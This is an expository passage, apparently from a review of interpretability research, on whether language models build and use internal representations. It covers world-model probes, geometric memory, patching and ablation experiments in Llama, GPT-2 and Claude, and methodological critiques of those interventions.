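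For example, two different lists of moves can produce the same board. A network that relies on the board should give both lists the same label in every dataset, even though the labels are arbitrary.

The main experiment used planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it on a small number of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

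F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Its predictions were poor. After further training on 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its predictions for five different samples. It found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law.

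Five types of network chose legal Othello moves about 90% of the time or more, but showed only a weak tendency to rely on the board when learning something new. Vafa and colleagues scored this tendency on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Training the transformer on Othello games left its score for treating identical boards alike at about 0.70, while its score for distinguishing different boards fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, did better on a simpler world in which an agent moves along a line of five positions.

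The Othello networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This makes sense because the original training rewarded only predicting the next move. However, boards that allow the same moves now can allow different ones later.

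These networks may still have had a world model. Li and colleagues think we should judge a network by its internal states, since even a look-up table can give perfect answers. Conversely, a network might represent the board accurately, but further training on a small dataset might fail to use that representation. It can therefore be true both that Othello-GPT represents the board, as probes found, and that networks trained on Othello make little use of the board in new tasks, as Vafa and colleagues found.

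With the planets, the comparison model had an easier task than the transformer because it received the masses. The force on a planet depends directly on its mass, but its positions contain little information about that mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit. The missing masses can't explain all of the transformer's errors, because it did have the positions, and three of the five formulas still ignored distance. But the five strange formulas don't mean that the network had learned five laws, since a program that searches for formulas will return one even when the predictions follow no simple rule.

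Vafa and colleagues also argue that how a network uses its knowledge on new tasks matters in practice, because people usually adapt large models to tasks the models weren't trained on. In their Othello tests, networks that scored higher on the inductive bias probe were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as working out which player had more discs.

### Facts stored as a map

Training can also produce more structure than a task seems to require. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) contrast a more useful kind of storage with the one we might expect from a network that memorises separate facts, which is a list with no link between things that never appeared together.

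In *associative memory*, each entity gets an arbitrary vector, and a separate matrix W records which entities go together. The score for a pair u and v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where Φ(u) is the vector for u. In *geometric memory*, the vectors themselves encode the connections, and in the simplest case the score is the dot product Φ(u) · Φ(v).

For example, suppose a network learns that Ann knows Ben and Ben knows Cal, and also that Xia knows Yan and Yan knows Zoe. A plain list gives Ann and Cal a score of 0, the same as Ann and Zoe, because neither pair appeared in training. If the network instead keeps only the strongest pattern in each group, Ann and Cal both get the vector (0.59, 0), Ben gets (0.84, 0), and Xia, Yan and Zoe get the corresponding values in the second coordinate. Ann and Ben then score 0.50, Ann and Cal score 0.35, and Ann and Zoe still score 0. The vectors now reflect the indirect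 connection between Ann and Cal, even though no training example paired them.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this on a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central point. They trained networks on every individual link, in both directions, and on examples that gave the end of a path and asked for its first point after the centre. They kept a quarter of the paths out of these examples for testing. The networks succeeded on graphs with up to 50,000 points, in some cases with 100% accuracy. If a network stored the links as a plain list, it would have to trace up to ten links backwards without writing out the steps in between, which should become exponentially harder to learn as the paths get longer. But the vectors for the two ends of a path were closer to each other than to those for other paths, so a single comparison could replace the chain of steps.

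The geometry appeared even when the researchers trained a network only on individual links, so the questions about paths hadn't caused it. Lack of room for a list wasn't the cause either, since the same training procedure could store the links as a list in small networks with the entities' vectors frozen. A list was also quicker to learn, taking two training steps on one tiny graph, while the geometry took about a hundred. In a simplified network, the researchers traced the geometry to training's tendency to favour the strongest overall patterns in the data. They leave open why it appears in transformers.

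These results don't necessarily contradict those of Balesni and colleagues, whose models couldn't combine two separately learned facts, because the conditions were very different. Balesni and colleagues used isolated chains of two facts, whereas these networks learned one large connected graph with links in both directions. The two-way links were important on the large graphs because they avoided the reversal curse.

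Geometric memory also has drawbacks. It is less exact than a list, so a network could infer a connection that doesn't exist, and changing one fact could disturb others. The evidence comes from abstract graphs, not ordinary language.

### The same outputs from different structures

Noroozizadeh and colleagues compared two ways of storing the same facts. A test on those facts alone would not distinguish the two. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about networks that generate identical images. They call a representation *fractured* when a network splits what should be one piece of information into separate parts, and *entangled* when things that should be independent affect each other.

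The four animals in space B illustrate both faults. Suppose a network identifies sea animals from the second coordinate, using one rule for birds and the opposite rule for mammals. It classifies all four animals correctly, but it has split one distinction into two rules and must work out an animal's class before it can apply either. If a change to the hidden state turned a penguin into a mammal and left the second coordinate alone, the network would reclassify it as a land animal. In space A, where one rule covers both classes, the network would still classify it as a sea animal after the same change.

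*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such cases as representations that are equivalent in everything we normally observe but differ when we intervene. This is also why Kumar and colleagues doubt that better benchmark scores necessarily mean better representations. This is still a conjecture for language models, as is Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis. Vafa and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the orbit model's predictions of positions were almost perfect but its outputs about the force that produced them were inconsistent.

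## Interventions: does inference depend on the representation?

To test whether a model's later layers rely on the information that probes and distance comparisons find, researchers change the hidden state while the model is running and observe the effect on its answer. Probes and distance comparisons can't show this themselves because they leave the hidden state unchanged. If a model uses one direction to represent habitat, moving a hidden state along that direction should change the model's answers about where an animal lives but not its other answers.

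### Four ways to change a hidden state

Most of these experiments split a hidden state h into a part inside a chosen subspace and a part outside it. Let the columns of a matrix W be directions of length 1, all at right angles, that span the subspace. Then

P = WWᵀ, inside part = Ph, outside part = (I − P)h

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. As an example, take the four animals and the subspace along the robin-to-penguin step, (0,2,1). The inside part of any hidden state is then (0,2,1) multiplied by (2h₂ + h₃)/5, where h₂ and h₃ are its second and third numbers.

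*Patching* copies the inside part from another run:

patched h = h + P(h_source − h)

In space A, patching from the penguin into the mouse moves the mouse from (3,0,0) to (3,2,1), the seal's exact position. The patch gives the mouse the penguin's habitat but leaves it a mammal. In space B, the same patch moves the mouse from (3,2,0) to (3,2.4,0.2), far from the seal at (3,0,1).

*Ablation* removes the inside part and keeps the rest. In space A, this merges the robin with the penguin and the mouse with the seal. In space B, the two birds also merge, but the mouse and the seal end up at (3,0.4,−0.8) and (3,−0.4,0.8), so a later layer could still distinguish them.

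*Isolation* does the opposite, keeping only the inside part. In space A it preserves habitat and loses the difference between birds and mammals.

In *transfer*, researchers take the step between two concepts in one context and add it to a concept in another. Adding the birds' step to the mouse gives the seal in space A, but in space B it gives (3,4,1), which is 4 units from the seal. A real model may store the same structure in different orientations in different contexts, so researchers sometimes rotate the step before adding it.

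| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Patching changes the answer as predicted | The subspace can carry the information that determines the answer | The patch works through a route the model doesn't normally use |
| Ablation makes answers worse | Something in the subspace is necessary | The altered state is so unusual that it disrupts later layers |
| Isolation leaves answers intact | The subspace is sufficient at that layer | Other parts of the hidden state may be sufficient too |
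| Transfer changes the answer as predicted | The two contexts share a structure of relations | The relations may hold between output words and not concepts |

### A subspace for concepts in Llama-3.1 70B

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied all four methods to the reverse dictionary task from their 2025 study. In this task, a model reads a description and supplies the word. With 24 examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1 70B gave the right word 88% of the time. The researchers intervened at the last token, just before the model produces its answer.

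They found the subspace in three steps:

1. At each layer, they identified the directions that accounted for 95% of the variation among concepts. These directions changed a lot from layer to layer in the first half of the model, then stayed much the same from about layer 40 onwards.
2. They looked for what layers 38 to 79 had in common, using a method that finds a single table of coordinates G, with one row per concept, that every layer can nearly reproduce. It minimises Σ‖G − XW‖² over the layers, where X holds a layer's hidden states and W is that layer's own linear map.
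3. To decide how many dimensions to keep, they shuffled the concepts separately in each layer 500 times. They kept the dimensions on which the real layers agreed more than 95% of the shuffled ones did.

This left 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. The procedure does not use the model's answers, so it can't have selected directions just because changing them has a large effect on those answers.

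The researchers then corrupted the prompt by mismatching the descriptions in the examples, mismatching the words in the examples, or replacing the final description, which is the query. They ran the corrupted prompt, patched in the subspace from a clean run, and measured how much of the loss this repaired:

normalised effect = [log p(patched) − log p(corrupted)] / [log p(clean) − log p(corrupted)]

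Here p is the probability of the right word. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the original probability.

| What they corrupted | Best recovery | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the examples | 90.9% | about 40 |
| Words in the examples | 87.8% | about 40 |
| The query | 98.2% | about 42 |

Because the measure uses logarithms, these figures can overstate how much of the original probability the patch restores. If corruption cut the probability of the right word from 0.8 to 0.001 and the patch raised it to 0.4, the normalised effect would be 90%, although the probability would be only half its original value.

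Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions recovered much less, but this is a fairly weak control. A random subspace of this size contains on average only 14% of the squared difference between two hidden states. The researchers built their subspace from the directions in which concepts vary most consistently, so it probably contains far more of that difference, and patching it changes the hidden state more. In experiments on word grids, Matsutani and colleagues used a stricter control that matched the size of the change as well as the number of dimensions.

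Keeping only the subspace left performance almost unchanged at most layers, with losses mainly at the end of the model. Where performance was almost unchanged, about a seventh of the dimensions held nearly everything the model needed for this task.

For the transfer test, Xu and colleagues measured the step from one concept's hidden state to another's with one set of examples in the prompt. They rotated this step to fit a different set of examples, using a rotation learned from other concepts, and added it to the first concept's hidden state under that new set. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it can't create relations that aren't already there. At layer 44, the log-probability of the second concept's word rose by 17.1 relative to that of the first. That multiplies the odds by about 27 million, nearly as much as when both sets of examples were the same. The score doesn't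 show how often the model's top answer changed, because the model may have very strongly preferred the first word initially.

The researchers also traced how the subspace forms. Attention heads in layers 17 to 40 mostly collect information from the examples, and later heads rely more on the query. Four other tasks, such as naming a country's capital, gave similar results in the same model. But the effects were weaker in smaller models, and in Qwen2.5 3B, random subspaces often did as well as the chosen one or better, so the findings don't hold for all language models.

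### Why ablation harms without abolishing

Removing the subspace made the model worse but didn't stop it from answering. The log-probability of the right word fell most at around layers 44 and 77, by somewhat more than 1. A drop of 1 would reduce a probability of 0.8 to about 0.29. The subspace is close to sufficient for the task at most layers, but it isn't strictly necessary.

One reason may be that the model holds the same information elsewhere. Xu and colleagues searched for high-variance linear structure that many layers share, so they would have missed a weaker or non-linear copy. Ablation was more harmful when they used 2,048 dimensions, which suggests that their subspace left out some useful information. Matsutani and colleagues faced the same problem because their grids took up only two to four dimensions out of thousands, and erasing those once could leave traces of the grid in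 other dimensions. They trained a new probe after each erasure, erased what it found, and reported results after 20 rounds.

A model can also compensate for an intervention. If an experimenter removes information from the last token at layer 44, attention in later layers can still read the description from earlier tokens. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, when discussing earlier work on ablation, that some components do little until another component fails. Ablation then underestimates how much the model normally relies on the part removed.

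Ablation can also exaggerate how much inference depends on the representation. Setting the inside part to zero removes what all the concepts have in common as well as what distinguishes them, and later layers may never have received such a state in training. Matsutani and colleagues avoided this by moving each word to the average of all the words in the grid, which removes only the differences.

Ablation did less harm as the prompt included more examples, while isolation kept working at deeper layers. Extra examples may give the model more ways to reach the same answer. This explanation fits the result at least as well as Xu and colleagues' view that the model relies on the subspace more robustly, since we would expect removing the subspace to do more harm if the model relied on it more.

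### A concept or just the next word?

In the reverse dictionary task, the concept and the answer are nearly the same thing, so a subspace that held only the upcoming word "moon" would pass many of these tests without representing anything else about the moon.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion weights questions such as which month comes three months after May. Shifting the hidden state of the starting month changed the answer mainly when done in the first two-thirds of the layers. Shifting the last token's hidden state towards a different answer worked mainly in the final third, where that state seems to encode the coming prediction.

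Nobody has shown that the larger model, Llama-3.1 70B, divides its layers in the same proportions, but if it does, the change would come at around layer 53. The strongest effects that Xu and colleagues found, at layers 40 to 44, would then be early enough to involve more than the next word, but the effects near layer 78 probably wouldn't. A better test would be to patch the concept of the moon into a prompt that asks for something else, such as the French word. If the answer became "lune", the subspace would hold something more general than an English word.

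Two-step questions avoid the problem because the intermediate concept isn't the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They broke the model's activity into features that each respond to something recognisable, and worked out which features influenced which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" a more likely output.

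The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". It would have answered "California" if the intervention had only inserted a word for it to repeat. Instead, later layers computed the new state's capital, as we would expect if the representation of the state supports inference. Swapping in Georgia produced "Atlanta", and swapping in China produced "Beijing". The China swap required a stronger intervention, perhaps because this pathway is better suited to US states.

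They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin that didn't go through Texas, so even for one question in one model, the answer depended only partly on the intermediate concept.

### Inference after a hidden change of rules

Zeng and Wang tested whether a particular geometry accompanies successful inference. In their task, the model is given one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "zir", and chooses left or right. A correct choice earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. The task has two hidden contexts, and the correct response to every word reverses whenever the context switches. Someone who has worked this out can infer all four new answers from one piece of evidence after a switch, while someone who has learned the words separately has to relearn each one.

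Each session had up to 320 trials and between 10 and 16 blocks. The prompt listed all the previous trials, one per line, with the correct response and the reward, regardless of what the model had chosen. Zeng and Wang first excluded sessions in which the model did no better than chance just before a switch, since it hadn't learned the basic rules. They then classed a session as showing inference if accuracy was significantly above 50% on the first new word after the one that revealed each switch.

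This cut-off is demanding with so few trials. In a session with 15 switches, a model needs at least 12 correct answers, so one with 11 (73%) counts as showing no inference. Across 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, 16.2% of sessions met this standard. Larger models met it more often than smaller ones, and people met it much more often than models.

The researchers measured the geometry by training a probe on hidden states for two of the words to tell the two contexts apart, then testing it on the other two words.

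| Measure of the context | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| CCGP | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| PS | 0.407 | 0.495 |

In sessions with inference, a probe trained to decode context from some words generalized better to others than in sessions without inference, and the change in representation between contexts was more consistent across words. Word identity was almost perfectly decodable in both groups. The differences between the groups were largest in the higher layers.

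Ordinary decoding accuracy rose almost as much as CCGP, so some of the improvement came from the context being easier to decode. Model size may also explain part of the difference, because larger models showed inference more often and their contexts were easier to decode. The statistical test shuffled sessions across all the models, so it doesn't separate the effect of inference from the effect of size. Within the sessions that showed inference, however, the context geometry was weaker on trials that the model got wrong, which is harder to explain by size.

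### What does the geometric training teach?

Zeng and Wang then ran two training experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned the models to predict responses and rewards in new sessions with different made-up words. The share of sessions showing inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. Context CCGP, measured over a broader set of conditions, rose from 0.591 to 0.666, and PS from 0.481 to 0.638. They didn't train for this geometry, so it seems to develop as a model gets better at the task, but this doesn't show that the geometry causes the improvement.

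The second experiment trained the geometry directly, without response prediction. The researchers grouped hidden states by context, correct response and reward, and averaged each group. They then trained the model to make the step from one context to the other as parallel as possible across all combinations of response and reward, and did the same for the steps between responses and between rewards. In the four-animal example, this training would push space B towards space A. The share of sessions showing inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first test word after a switch rose from 0.45 to 0.63.

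That is an impressive effect for a training objective that doesn't include predicting an answer. But the procedure trains more than geometry, because it groups hidden states by the true context and the correct response, which the model is supposed to infer. The steps can become parallel only if the hidden states reflect these labels, so the training rewards the model for inferring the context from the trial history. It also encourages a consistent direction for "left" versus "right", which is close to teaching the answer.

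One useful control would repeat the procedure with shuffled labels, to measure how much of the improvement comes from additional training on these sequences. Another would train the model to make the context easy to decode without requiring parallel steps. If that worked just as well, parallelism wouldn't be the important factor. Zeng and Wang report neither control, but they did find that training only the lower layers raised accuracy by 0.048, which wasn't statistically significant, while training only the higher layers raised it by 0.206. So exposure to the labels isn't enough on its own, although the lower layers may have had too little information about the context to benefit from them.

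This experiment shows that a training procedure that changes the geometry can improve inference. Patching instead tests whether an existing model uses a representation when producing an answer.

### Can patching create the pathway it finds?

Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always x. The first value has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

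Suppose we run the network with x = 1 and patch from a run with x = 5, along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The hidden states are (1,0,1) and (5,0,5), which differ by 4 in the first value. The patch splits this difference equally between the first two values, giving (3,2,1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch worked by switching on the second value, which is normally always zero, so this result doesn't show that we have found where the network stores x.

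The same thing can happen in a language model's feed-forward step. In GPT-2 small, the second matrix in this step turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the result. Makelov and colleagues used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, whom the model should name as Mary. They searched for a direction that encoded which name came first, and patched it to make the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

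| Direction patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| In the feed-forward step | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| In the hidden state after the layer | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. Most of the effect in the feed-forward step depended on a part that can't influence the output by itself, which is the warning sign. Patching the whole step didn't reduce the preference at all. The direction in the hidden state passed the same check easily.

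In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They say a search has found nothing if the resulting patch flips only 4.2% of answers, and note that their own searches often score far higher, around 85% in one case. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how much the patch changes the model's preference for the right name, because several components may contribute to an answer. GPT-2 normally favoured the right name by about 33 to 1. The patch cut this preference by 46.7% on a logarithmic scale, to about 6.5 to 1, which is a real effect even if the answer rarely flips.

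Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. In the three-value network, the third value carries x, but when they remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. This happens only because they leave the shortened direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the patch gives 5 again. It also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, so the test can't tell the two apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in such a small example, since rotating the coordinates swaps the two directions. The GPT-2 results are therefore better evidence.

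In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction might only return the answer from the other run. The most useful recommendation in Wu and colleagues' reply is to fit a direction to many examples and test it on others.

The study of Llama-3.1 70B meets these standards fairly well. It patched the hidden state, chose its subspace without using the answers, and tested transfer on new concepts. Rodriguez and colleagues' search for a "kind of" value is somewhat more open to criticism because it looked for whatever changed the answer, though they tested the result on new pairs.

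A more general worry is that patched hidden states may be unlike any that the model produces itself. Suppose natural states lie on a unit circle centered at (0,0). Combining the first coordinate of (0,1) with the second coordinate of (1,0) gives (0,0), which is not on the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes the natural states could form, replacing coordinates one at a time will eventually produce unnatural states. It also finds such states in practice with three popular methods. Results from unnatural states can still be correct, but they are weaker evidence about what the model does in ordinary use. Researchers can at least report how far their patched states are from natural ones.

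### Can a flexible enough map prove anything?

To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers map its hidden states to the algorithm's variables, usually with a linear map. They then swap the value of one variable between two runs, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with their "kind of" value. The share of answers that match the algorithm's predictions is called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

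*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that with non-linear maps, interchange accuracy exceeded 80% even on models with random weights, which can't have learned the algorithm. A flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself. As long as different inputs produce different hidden states, the map can label each state with whatever value the algorithm requires. After a swap, it can translate the new labels back into a hidden state that produces the right output. A similar problem arises in probing when a large probe memorises its training data.

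Requiring linear maps prevents most of this, but a linear search could miss the real representations that aren't linear, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Much as with probes, the practical answer is to use the simplest map that works, test it on new cases, and apply the same search to a network with random weights. If the random network scores nearly as well, the score comes from the map rather than from what the trained network learned. The objection is weaker against the concept subspace in Llama-3.1 70B and the swap from Texas to California, because neither relied on a flexible map trained to produce the right answers.

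### Why some representations are used and others are inert

Llama-3.1 70B relies on a subspace for concepts, while Lepori and colleagues found that representations of word grids were largely inert. These findings can both be true because the studies tested different things. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *deployable* in a context if it isn't inert there, and *flexibly deployable* if it isn't inert in contexts other than the one that produced it. The patching results show that the concept subspace is deployable for the task that gives rise to it. The grid experiments were a harder test, because the model had to build a map from a random walk and then use it for something else.

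The concepts also differed. The moon appeared many times in Llama-3.1 70B's training data, and the model's later layers had learned to turn representations of it into suitable words, so the prompt only had to show what kind of answer was needed. The position of "apple" on a grid exists only in the prompt. Attention can create a pattern of distances that matches the grid, but later layers may never have been trained to read positions from those directions. In Zeng and Wang's task, which used made-up words, the model could answer straight after seeing each word, yet most models rarely showed inference until they had further training. New structure can therefore be hard to use even without a delay.

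Delay also seems to matter. The interventions on concepts changed the last token just before the model answered. In the grid experiments, just a few formatting tokens before the answer lowered performance, though much of the success without those tokens may have come from copying.

The order of processing may explain why. Attention at a given layer can read only what earlier tokens have computed by that layer. If a grid becomes clear at layer 26 of a 32-layer model, later tokens can't use it until layer 27, which leaves few layers for finding a word's position, applying a rule and producing the answer. Lepori and colleagues suggest making such information available to earlier layers, through training or by intervening on the model. Having the model write out its reasoning also gets around the limit, because each written word passes through all the layers again.

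Demonstrations on other grids made models use the final grid more, and two results suggest how. With demonstrations, the last token gave relatively more attention to the random walk and less to the examples of the rule. The grid's representation also shifted in a direction almost at right angles to the subspace that encoded it, and Matsutani and colleagues suggest that later layers can read it more easily there. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. One could test it by adding the same shift to a prompt with no demonstrations and checking whether accuracy improves.

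None of these studies varies both familiarity and delay, so it isn't clear which matters more. An experiment could test one model on one rule, using either familiar relations or relations just defined in the prompt, and ask for the answer either immediately or after unrelated text. If the delay hurt performance only on the new relations, the main obstacle would be that later layers haven't learned to use them. If it hurt performance equally on both, the problem would be carrying any representation forward to a later token.
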